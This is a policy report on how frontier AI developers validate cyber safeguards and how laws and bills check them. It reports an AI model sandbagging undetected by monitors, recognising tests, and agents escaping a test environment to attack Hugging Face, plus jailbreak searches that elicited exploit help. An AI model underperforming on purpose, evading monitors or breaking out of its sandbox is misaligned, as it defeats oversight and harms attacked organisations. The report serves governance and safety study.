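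Running 30,000 trials would be a large but feasible task. On AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attempts had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. At those rates, 30,000 trials would cost about $5 million and take about 19 days with a thousand running at once. Many would end sooner because the service would block them.

### Why attackers break the formula

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the attempts the service will face after release. Attackers undermine both assumptions.

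Attackers don't choose their methods at random, and they need only one that works. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 methods, each in 100 different wordings, and that a method works either in nearly every wording or in none. The developer has then run closer to 300 trials than 30,000, and a clean result shows only that about 99% of such methods fail.

Attackers also learn from each refusal and tell each other what works. A universal jailbreak is a method that works for many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. The average failure rate before anyone finds one doesn't predict the rate afterward. The rate may be below 1 in 10,000 at first, then rise to nearly 100% once someone posts the jailbreak on a forum, and stay there until the developer blocks it.

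One remedy is to count campaigns instead of prompts. In some of its tests, OpenAI let automated attackers adapt to the model's answers, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. A developer could likewise treat each outside team's campaign as one trial, with a stated number of weeks and dollars. But there are few teams. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra's safeguards, with more information about what was blocking them than an ordinary user gets, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. If they were a random sample of equally capable attackers, four failed campaigns would show with 95% confidence only that such a team succeeds less than 53% of the time. Lowering that limit to below 10% would take 29 teams, all of which would have to fail.

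Testing by four teams with privileged information is still better evidence than testing with thousands of outdated prompts. OpenAI's internal testers had even more information, since they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. One measured part of their automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. Variations on established attacks produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI then added protections against those jailbreaks.

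Those findings were useful, but acting on them changed the product during testing. Strictly, the count of clean trials starts again after each fix, because rerunning the old attack shows only that the old weakness has been fixed.

The model can also make a test unreliable. When OpenAI simulated internal coding work with Astra, the model's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 8.83% of runs. The figure was 0.75% for the real work behind the simulation, which several models had done. When told to underperform, Astra could also do so without its monitors noticing. These problems matter most for claims about what a model does on its own initiative, because those claims depend on good behaviour in a test predicting behaviour outside it.

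### Judging the remaining risk

Even if the claim holds, some attackers will succeed. If attackers made 200,000 attempts a year, the limit would allow up to 20 working exploits. If 5% of those led to an attack costing $50 million on average, the expected harm would be $50 million a year, well below the $1 billion limit that Anterola and colleagues used. But if each exploit also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a billion-dollar incident, the yearly chance of at least one such incident would be about 2%. All four inputs are invented. A developer might accept the first result and reject the second, so it should decide what it would accept before seeing either.

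OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a standard that doesn't specify a failure rate. OpenAI's public safeguards section summarises an internal report, which informed an advisory group's recommendation and then the leadership's decision. OpenAI has a good reason to keep some of the report private, since details of a safeguard help people get around it. But publishing the acceptance limit would help attackers very little, and without that limit an outsider can't tell whether the evidence was strong enough or only better than last time.

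### Validating again after a change

Under ISO 13485, a device maker has to judge how significant a design change is, then review, test and approve it before putting it into effect. In Tartal's example, the maker moves a rescue device from a bag to a life-vest pocket and tests it again in the vest.

AI services change constantly, and they can change in important ways without any change to the model's parameters. Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion of exploit tasks from 2.4% to 92% by changing who was asking and what the safeguards allowed. On September 29, less than four weeks after release, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works for weeks has more chances to go wrong than one that answers a question, so evidence from the original product wouldn't automatically apply to dots.

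Repeating 30,000 trials after every small update would be wasteful. The FDA's compromise for AI in medical devices is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker states in advance which changes it may make and what would trigger a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, calls these plans the standout innovation in the FDA's approach. It also reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices but no generative ones, so nobody has yet tried the plans on anything like a frontier model.

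For the claim above, such a plan might let the developer tighten a filter or fix a bug after rerunning the known attacks. New training, a new tool, weaker refusals or a wider group of vetted users would require fresh attack campaigns.

### What the law requires, and what it leaves open

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring validation. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and secure the model against theft. It doesn't set a minimum number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

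The voluntary code of practice fills in some of this detail. Its signatories promise to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk meets those criteria. They also promise safeguards that take into account how the model is released and that withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain it.

California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews whether they are adequate when deciding to deploy a model. It must also publish a summary of its assessment when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer chooses the tests, the pass mark and the sample size. The law doesn't require it to run the kind of validation study described here,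 or to hold back a model that does badly in one. But the developer must follow its own framework, so a specific commitment there would hold it to more than the statute itself requires.

The table uses OpenAI's class names. The entries marked as proposed apply the logic of device regulation to these classes. They are illustrative and not binding.

| Evidence before release | Below High | High | Critical |
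|---|---|---|---|
| Documented adversarial testing | Law: EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(a), if the model has systemic risk | Law: same provision | Law: same provision |
| Published summary of the catastrophic-risk assessment | Law: California section 22757.12(c), for large developers | Law: same provision | Law: same provision |
| Risk within the developer's own criteria | Promised: signatories of the EU code | Promised: signatories of the EU code | Promised: signatories of the EU code |
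| Strong cyber safeguards before release | Proposed: basic refusals and monitoring | Promised: OpenAI | Promised: OpenAI |
| Safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions during development | Proposed: isolated testing | Proposed: isolated testing and monitoring | Promised: OpenAI |
| Failure rate shown with 95% confidence | Proposed: below 1 in 100 (300 clean trials) | Proposed: below 1 in 1,000 (3,000) | Proposed: below 1 in 10,000 (30,000) |
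| Clean campaigns by separate outside teams | Proposed: none | Proposed: 4 | Proposed: 29 |

The legal duties are the same in every column because, under these AI laws, a model's cyber class does not by itself change them. American device law, by contrast, becomes much more demanding as the class rises. Where the required evidence does become stricter, the change comes from a company's promise or from a proposal. Requiring 29 teams may be impractical because few organisations do this work well, and a regulator might accept fewer teams with more time.

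### Open weights

Most of Astra's safeguards are in the service around the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers, account reviews or identity checks, which leaves only the model's own training as a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum reports that retraining on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo learned refusals. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, may be almost as easy to reverse.

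The claim of 1 in 10,000 would give no assurance for such a model. Nobody limits or records the attempts, so an attacker could automate 100,000 of them and expect ten successes. The developer would have to claim that the model lacks the ability even after a competent attacker has retrained it and given it better tools. To validate that claim, the developer would have to retrain the model for attack under secure conditions, with a budget at least as large as a likely attacker's, and show that the model still fails to carry out the attacks.

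Because the developer can't recall the copies, a mistake would also be permanent, and better tools may make the copies more dangerous each year. Both are reasons for a wider safety margin than a hosted model needs. For a model in the Critical class, the test would be pointless, since the model has already shown the ability that the developer would need to rule out.

### Where drug-style approval fits badly

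Developers could adopt everything described so far voluntarily. A stronger proposal is approval regulation, in which the government requires tests and can refuse release if the results are poor. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the approval system for new drugs could work for frontier models. They stress that the testing and the veto reinforce each other. A company tests more thoroughly when it needs permission to sell, and it has a reason to behave well when it will need approval for another product in a few years.

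Researchers found that the drug approval system depends on conditions that frontier AI often doesn't meet. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, and data from thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same drug. But customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new software, and it isn't clear when the result counts as a new product that needs new approval.

Unlike an unapproved drug on a shelf, an unreleased model can harm the public. It can be stolen, or it can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents later did at Hugging Face. Approval at release comes too late to prevent such harm, and Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some training and development should need approval as well.

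Their more fundamental objection to testing is that there may be no sound basis for estimating the probability of the worst AI risks, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone. With drugs, by contrast, researchers know from long experience that liver damage can occur, how to measure it and roughly how often to expect it. Testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

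Enforcement is a further problem. Even drug companies don't always finish the studies they promise. Five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) to study those drugs further. AI developers face far less supervision than drug companies or banks, and work could move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforceability and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks the greatest obstacles.

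Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect products and remove them from the market, but not veto new drugs. Review before sale was added in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as the science of testing improved. European drug rules became stricter and closer to the American ones, so regulators did not always compete to be the most lenient. Large training runs need so much computing that data-centre operators might notice an unreported one. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is a poor plan if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

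*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, cites their paper but still argues for "earnest consideration" of such regulation. It recommends building the necessary capacity first, so the disagreement is partly about timing.

The testing objection has become weaker for cyber risk in particular. Drug regulators often accept a substitute measure, such as tumour size, when measuring survival would take years. Control of a simulated network is a similar substitute for a real attack, and developers can repeat the test thousands of times without endangering anyone. The substitute is imperfect, since AISI's ranges, for example, lack defenders, but drug researchers also argue about their substitute measures.

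A harder problem is that developers can't test a model against next year's attackers, who will have read about this year's safeguards, whereas a drug trial can recruit people who resemble future patients. Approval for a cyber-capable model would therefore make more sense as a licence that expires unless the developer keeps passing tests that use new attack campaigns.

The enforcement objection has weakened less. Chinese developers made both of the open-weight models that AISI placed four to seven months behind the best closed ones. An American approval rule could delay public access to a dangerous model by only about that long, unless other countries adopted similar rules.

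## Who checks the risk class and the safety evidence

A developer could produce all the evidence described in the previous section by itself, and American law gives outsiders little power to check it. Legislators have proposed outside auditors, government testers and licences as remedies. The table shows the status of the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who sets the class or standard | Who tests | When | Who can block release |
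|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | The statute by size, the developer by capability | The developer | Before release | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Law | The Act by computing power; the European Commission can add models | The developer, and the EU's AI Office if it chooses | Before and after release | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced | The bill by size, the developer by capability | The developer, with a licensed verifier checking the largest ones | Verifier reports at least every six months | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
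| American AI Security Act | Introduced | The Commerce Department | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Up to 60 days before release | The government, if it meets its deadline |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | A new Commerce Department regulator | Independent verifiers | Before release | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use or release | The Commerce Secretary |

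Illinois's SB 315, most of which takes effect in January 2027, adds an outside audit to large developers' duties. A June executive order and a September accord between the White House and AI companies also call for outside testing or auditing, but neither binds developers.

Any of the bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259–173 or more in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. The law firm note *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected AI regulation.

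### No cyber classes in the legal texts

SB 53, the AI Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act don't define graded cyber risk classes like OpenAI's High and Critical. They also don't specify which safeguards a model needs once it can, for example, find zero-days without help.

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI development spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter argued that tying duties to investment spares smaller companies needless red tape. But a developer must meet both thresholds, so one that had spent $30 billion and earned $4 billion would not count as very large, even if its model were highly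 dangerous.

Regulators could add detail later. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and outside assessments, and these requirements could include cyber thresholds. The SAFE AI Act goes further by requiring models to meet government safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Those could become the first legal design standards for cyber safeguards. The American AI Security Act makes serious cyber threats a subject of review but does not specify what level of capability is too high.

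### Self-assessment with publication

SB 53 doesn't require an outside evaluation of any particular model, so the people who know a model best test it, and no outside reviewer delays its release. A large developer must still describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, and its published summary must state the extent of their involvement.

TechBriefly (2025) lists whistleblower protection among SB 53's main provisions. Employees may see the test results themselves, while outsiders see only what the developer publishes after redactions, so protected employees can report some of the problems an auditor would otherwise find. This check depends on an employee noticing the problem and being willing to report it.

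Publishing a developer's framework makes some bad behaviour visible. If a developer deletes its cyber thresholds after a model exceeds them, as xAI did in 2025, anyone can compare the two versions of the framework, but they can't make the company restore the thresholds.

Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, argues that competition makes self-policing hard to sustain even for well-meaning companies, because those that put safety first risk falling behind (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). This argument is stronger than one that assumes bad faith, because it also applies to careful developers, who might want a rule that also slowed their rivals.

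### Auditors and verifiers

The July text of the U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act provides for two outside checks. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework. Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

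The annual audit differs from the licensed verifier's review much as design verification differs from design validation. A developer with a weak framework could follow it fully and pass the audit. Only the licensed verifier would check whether the framework made the model safe, and developers other than the very largest would not have to hire one.

The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would check internal use as well as public release. Developers could impose security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. It would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the findings first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would correct, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough.

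These reports would be due at least every six months, and a developer wouldn't need a favourable one before releasing a model. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready for outside testing less than three months after it released GPT-6 Astra, so a whole model generation could fall between two reports. The bill partly deals with this by requiring the verifier to report within seven days of concluding that a new capability has invalidated an earlier finding, and by letting the government order an extra assessment at any time.

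A bad report wouldn't stop a release by itself either. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If the failing were serious but less urgent, the developer would face no penalty in the verification section for failing the safety test itself, though that section does penalise withholding access or failing to respond. However, the bill tells the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

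It would also take a long time to start. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. Even if the department licensed a verifier that same day, developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028.

Representative Lori Trahan announced a revision of the bill on November 19. It would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July text would have barred them from imposing new duties of this kind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte, who introduced the original, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision still relies on independent verifiers and contains no binding federal safety standards.

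Some developers may have outside auditors much sooner. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The September accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not break any law. No statute specifies what the auditors must examine or how independent they must be.

### The benefit-against-risk test

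A verifier under the July text would have to apply a definition of acceptable safety that requires the developer to reduce risk enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Catastrophic risk has nearly the same meaning as in the state laws, so only very large single incidents count.

In its simplest form, the test is:

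B > p × H

B is the expected benefit per year, p is the yearly chance of a catastrophic incident, and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model finds unreported flaws in widely used software, which helps both software makers fix them and attackers exploit them. The table gives invented figures for three ways of releasing the model, with H set at $100 billion.

| Release condition | Benefits a year | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss a year | Benefits minus loss |
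|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | $2 billion | 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Vetted users | $15 billion | 0.5% | $0.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Public service | $20 billion | 12% | $12 billion | $8 billion |

All three pass the test. But opening the model to the public adds $5 billion in benefits and $11.5 billion in expected losses compared with vetted access, so that step does more harm than good. The test misses this because it compares total benefits with total losses, without comparing the release to safer alternatives. A verifier could catch this mistake if the rules required each step towards wider access to add more in benefits than in expected losses.

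The public release passes only if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. If experts' estimates ran from 2% to 30%, a developer could cite the low end and a critic the high end. The word "ensure" suggests that the developer should have to show a margin of safety, but the text sets no confidence level. It also sets no upper limit on risk, so a model that brought $500 billion a year in benefits could pass with almost a 50% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.

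The comparison also weighs a model's benefits against catastrophic losses only, so it can leave out ordinary cybercrime. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, public access to a very capable model would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime, but only about one incident above the billion-dollar threshold every 25 years. If each such incident cost $3 billion, the catastrophic loss would average $120 million a year, and a model with $1 billion in benefits would easily pass. A verifier might subtract ordinary cybercrime from the benefits, but the definition doesn't require this.

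American device law also weighs benefits against risks. A test that ignored benefits could keep defenders from using a model that prevents more attacks than it enables. But the patient who takes the risk of using a medical device is usually the one who hopes to benefit, and a clinical trial can measure both. With a cyber-capable model, a browser maker that patches quickly might get most of the benefit while a power plant that can't patch bears most of the risk. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses, or how to compare deaths with dollars.

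It also doesn't say what to compare the model with. If several companies already sell models that find the same flaws, a new one adds little for defenders and may add little for attackers. The verifier should use the same baseline for defensive work and attacks, because a developer that counted all the defensive work customers did with its model, but only the attacks that no rival's model could have supported, would overstate the model's net benefit.

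### Government testing

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly bars using the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make such a review mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the NSA the model along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry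 out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

That deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it makes safety depend on staffing. A team that reviewed one model at a time and took 30 days for each could finish about 12 reviews a year. If developers submitted 20 new or substantially modified models in a year, some would reach the public without a completed review, and the agency might be unable to tell in advance which ones needed the most attention.

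The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. Rep. Sara Jacobs makes the same connection in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that companies write their own rules while their models escape test environments and attack other companies.

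Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the leading bills, but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Under the July FRONTIER text, a first verifier's report could take even longer. Of the three bills they compare, SAFE, FRONTIER and MONITOR, only SAFE has a sponsor from each party. Its sponsors released the text as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, so Congress can't vote on it yet.

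Europe already has some of these powers. Since August 2026, Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act have let the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means, and can bring in independent experts. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

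A developer doesn't need the AI Office's permission to put a model on the market, and the Office doesn't have to test each one. But a company planning a risky release would have to consider that the Office might later examine the model and order it off the European market.

### Licensing

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would do the testing, so the government would decide without running every experiment itself.

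A licensing law differs in practice from the American AI Security Act mainly when the government is slow. Licensing generally keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, while the NSA review allows release once the deadline passes. If the reviewers were equally short of staff, licensing would delay useful models and the deadline would let unexamined ones through. For a model in a class like OpenAI's Critical, whose misuse could cause billions of dollars in damage, a few weeks' delay will often do less harm than releasing the model unexamined. That is much less clear for an ordinary model, which is a good reason to make the approval requirement depend on a model's capability class.

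Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles advanced models. If so, a statute could at least give developers a defined procedure. Under an informal understanding, officials can pressure a company without publishing a standard, and the company can ignore them if it thinks it can withstand the pressure.

### Who is fit to do the checking

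Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing, Saxena reported. The two groups disagree more about who should do the audits than about whether to require them.

A developer that hires its own verifier can also replace it. If a verifier had four clients that paid equal fees, losing one over a critical report would cost it a quarter of its income. The July FRONTIER text bans fees that depend on the result of an annual audit and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. It also requires the Commerce Department to write rules on licensed verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding.

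The threat of losing its licence would work against a verifier's conflict of interest. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence is the main sanction. If only two or three organisations could do the work, officials might hesitate to close one. Having the government assign verifiers and pay them from a common fee would reduce the conflict more directly, but it would also make them more dependent on the government of the day.

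Auditors can have ties to a developer other than payment. Hot Air's opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the auditors a new law would rely on belong to a network connected to Anthropic, its founders and its investors. Its personal accusations are unproven, but the field's experts are a small community who move between companies and research groups. SaferAI, for example, scored G42's safety framework after helping to write it. Strict independence rules would exclude some of the people best able to find a problem, so disclosure and a second, unconnected reviewer may work better than a ban on all such ties.

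Gottheimer says outside organisations can help developers but don't have the capacity or security clearances to replace government review. Clearances matter for cyberattacks because intelligence agencies may know which methods foreign states use and which systems are most exposed. A verifier without that information could design tests that miss the most realistic attack. Giving some of the verifier's staff clearances would help. It would also help to have a private team test the ordinary safeguards and a government team run the classified tests.

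Government testers have conflicts of their own. The NSA defends American systems but also develops exploits, including one that later helped NotPetya spread. If a review showed that a model could find valuable zero-days, such an agency might be tempted to use them before telling the software makers. The Commerce Department doesn't have that temptation but may have less technical expertise. Britain's AISI shows that a civilian government body can test frontier models at a high level, though it needed five months and a private partner to build its hardest cyber range.

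The most common objection to all of this is delay. A 60-day review would have taken up about two-thirds of the time between the releases of some recent models, and defenders would also have had to wait for whatever those models could find. President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. If American developers couldn't work on later models during a 60-day delay, it would use up between a quarter and half of the four-to-seven-month lead that AISI measured on cyber tasks. A review that only held back release would use up much less of it, because research could continue.

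### Amodei's proposals and their critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards stronger checks during 2026. In June he asked for mandatory testing, going beyond the executive order, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 he proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release.
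2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
3. Evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government could stop a model's training or use if its abilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

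Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it, including which safeguards they use against cyberattacks and how they test them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the new rules. He welcomed the White House accord but warned that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public. He responds to the objection about China by proposing tighter export controls, which he says would keep American developers far enough ahead to be careful.

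Amodei's plan has most in common with SAFE, which would also place evaluators inside companies and cover internal use. The plan leaves open whether the testers would be officials or licensed private organisations, which is the main difference between SAFE and the other two bills. Anthropic has already adopted some of the ideas. It says it works with evaluators who have inside access, and it postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law.

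Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think it is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, who says nothing in it would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright and pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules.

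Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to case-by-case approval itself. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Their objection applies to every arrangement that relies on testing. It is most persuasive for harm that a model might do on its own initiative, because a model can recognise a test and behave differently. It is weaker for misuse by attackers, because a test on a cyber range can show directly that a model can take over a network. A failed attempt on the range is still poor evidence of safety, so a regulator can use tests more confidently to put a model in a higher class than to approve one.

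Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei says passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock has proposed writing Amodei's principles into a strong federal bill, so that Anthropic would have to support or oppose it in public.

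## What corrective action would require after release

Testing before release misses some faults, and attackers keep looking for new ones afterwards. Device law therefore sets out what makers must do about a fault in a product already in use. AI developers have begun to face similar duties, but most only require them to report incidents to an authority, and very few require them to fix the cause.

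### How device makers correct a fault

Suppose hospitals find that an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, sometimes delivers a double dose. The maker would have seven things to do:

1. Detect the fault, by collecting complaints and looking for a pattern.
2. Contain it, by stopping shipments and telling hospitals to set the affected pumps aside.
3. Find the cause, such as a timing error in one version of the software.
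4. Correct it, by installing repaired software on every affected pump.
5. Prevent a recurrence, by working out why the tests missed the error and checking other products that share the code.
6. Check that the remedy worked, in new tests and in later complaints.
7. Notify the regulator and everyone who has a pump.

Hospitals need a first warning at the second step, before the notification that comes last on the list, or they will keep using the pump. ISO 13485, the standard that US device law now adopts, requires makers to act without undue delay and in proportion to the effects of the fault. They must also confirm that the fix has not made the device less safe, and review whether it worked.

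A device maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. If it repairs or removes devices to reduce a health risk, it must also report that within ten working days.

A recall can mean repairing a product where it is or taking it back. Makers start most recalls themselves, and the FDA assigns each one a class. The last column of the table is a proposed list of comparable faults in an AI model and has no legal force.

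| Recall class | The FDA's test | Comparable fault in a model (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | A published jailbreak that gives anyone working exploits for unreported flaws |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | A filter that misses some requests for help with known flaws |
| III | Harm is unlikely | An error in a published test result |

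Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes. A Class I device is the least risky, while a Class I recall is the most urgent. A recall's class depends on the fault rather than the product, so contaminated tongue depressors could lead to a Class I recall, and a brain implant in a misprinted box could lead to a Class III recall. Similarly, a model in OpenAI's Critical class could have a trivial fault, and a model in the High class could have one that needs attention within the hour.

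The hazard also determines how far a recall reaches, from wholesalers down to individual users, and how many recipients the maker has to contact to confirm that they got the notice and acted on it. If a maker won't act on a serious danger, the FDA can order it to stop distribution and warn users, and can order a recall after giving the maker a chance to be heard. For lesser dangers, the FDA can order a maker to repair, replace or refund a badly designed device that poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

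### The same steps for a model

| Step | What a developer could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor use, take outside reports and search old logs | Misuse spread over many accounts can look ordinary |
| Contain | Suspend accounts, limit access to vetted users, switch off tools, pause a training run | Attackers can open new accounts |
| Find the cause | Use logs to work out whether the model, its safeguards or its test environment failed | The reason for a model's behaviour may stay unclear |
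| Correct | Update the safeguards, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model | Each of these can also stop legitimate work |
| Prevent a recurrence | Retrain the model, and apply the fix to other models and to internal use | A fix for one method may miss its variants |
| Check the remedy | Run new attack campaigns and watch for repeats | Serious incidents are rare, so a quiet month is weak evidence |
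| Notify | Warn victims, software makers and authorities | A warning can tell attackers about the fault |

Suspending an account is the quickest measure and affects the fewest people. It works against one criminal group but not against a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum. For a public jailbreak, the developer would have to restrict access for everyone until it had updated its safeguards.

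Returning to an earlier version is a standard remedy for faulty software, but it is riskier for AI models and helps only if the earlier model lacks the fault. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra refused far more cyber jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Going back to Sol would reduce what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals, but it would also make the refusals easier to get past. The developer would need to know which effect was larger before switching.

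Withdrawing the model cuts off defenders who use it as well as attackers. Pausing training doesn't protect the public, but it matters when the model itself is causing harm during development. Warning victims is the most unusual step, because an organisation under attack may not know that an AI model is involved, whereas a pump maker's customers know they own a pump. The developer's logs may be the only record of who the targets were.

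Speed matters most in containment. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers use a newly published jailbreak ten times in the first hour and that the rate doubles every six hours. They would use it about 260 times in the first 12 hours and 1,300 times in the first 24, so a developer that took a day to block it would allow five times as much misuse as one that took half a day. Reporting deadlines measured in days are too slow for containment, so the developer has to be ready to act before any official has read the report.

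### Duties to report

California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, obliges developers to report a critical safety incident. The term covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this leads to a death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury;
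- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives lists the same four events but drops the injury requirement from the first and third. This definition is more useful for preventing harm, because a stolen model or an escaped agent would have to be reported before it hurt anyone.

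But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that leaves its test environment seems to qualify, but a developer could argue that it never lost the ability to switch the agent off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" in another proposal with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still hadn't settled which incidents were reportable.

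| Measure | Status | Deadline for reporting | Duty or power to correct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer must follow the response plan in its own framework | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
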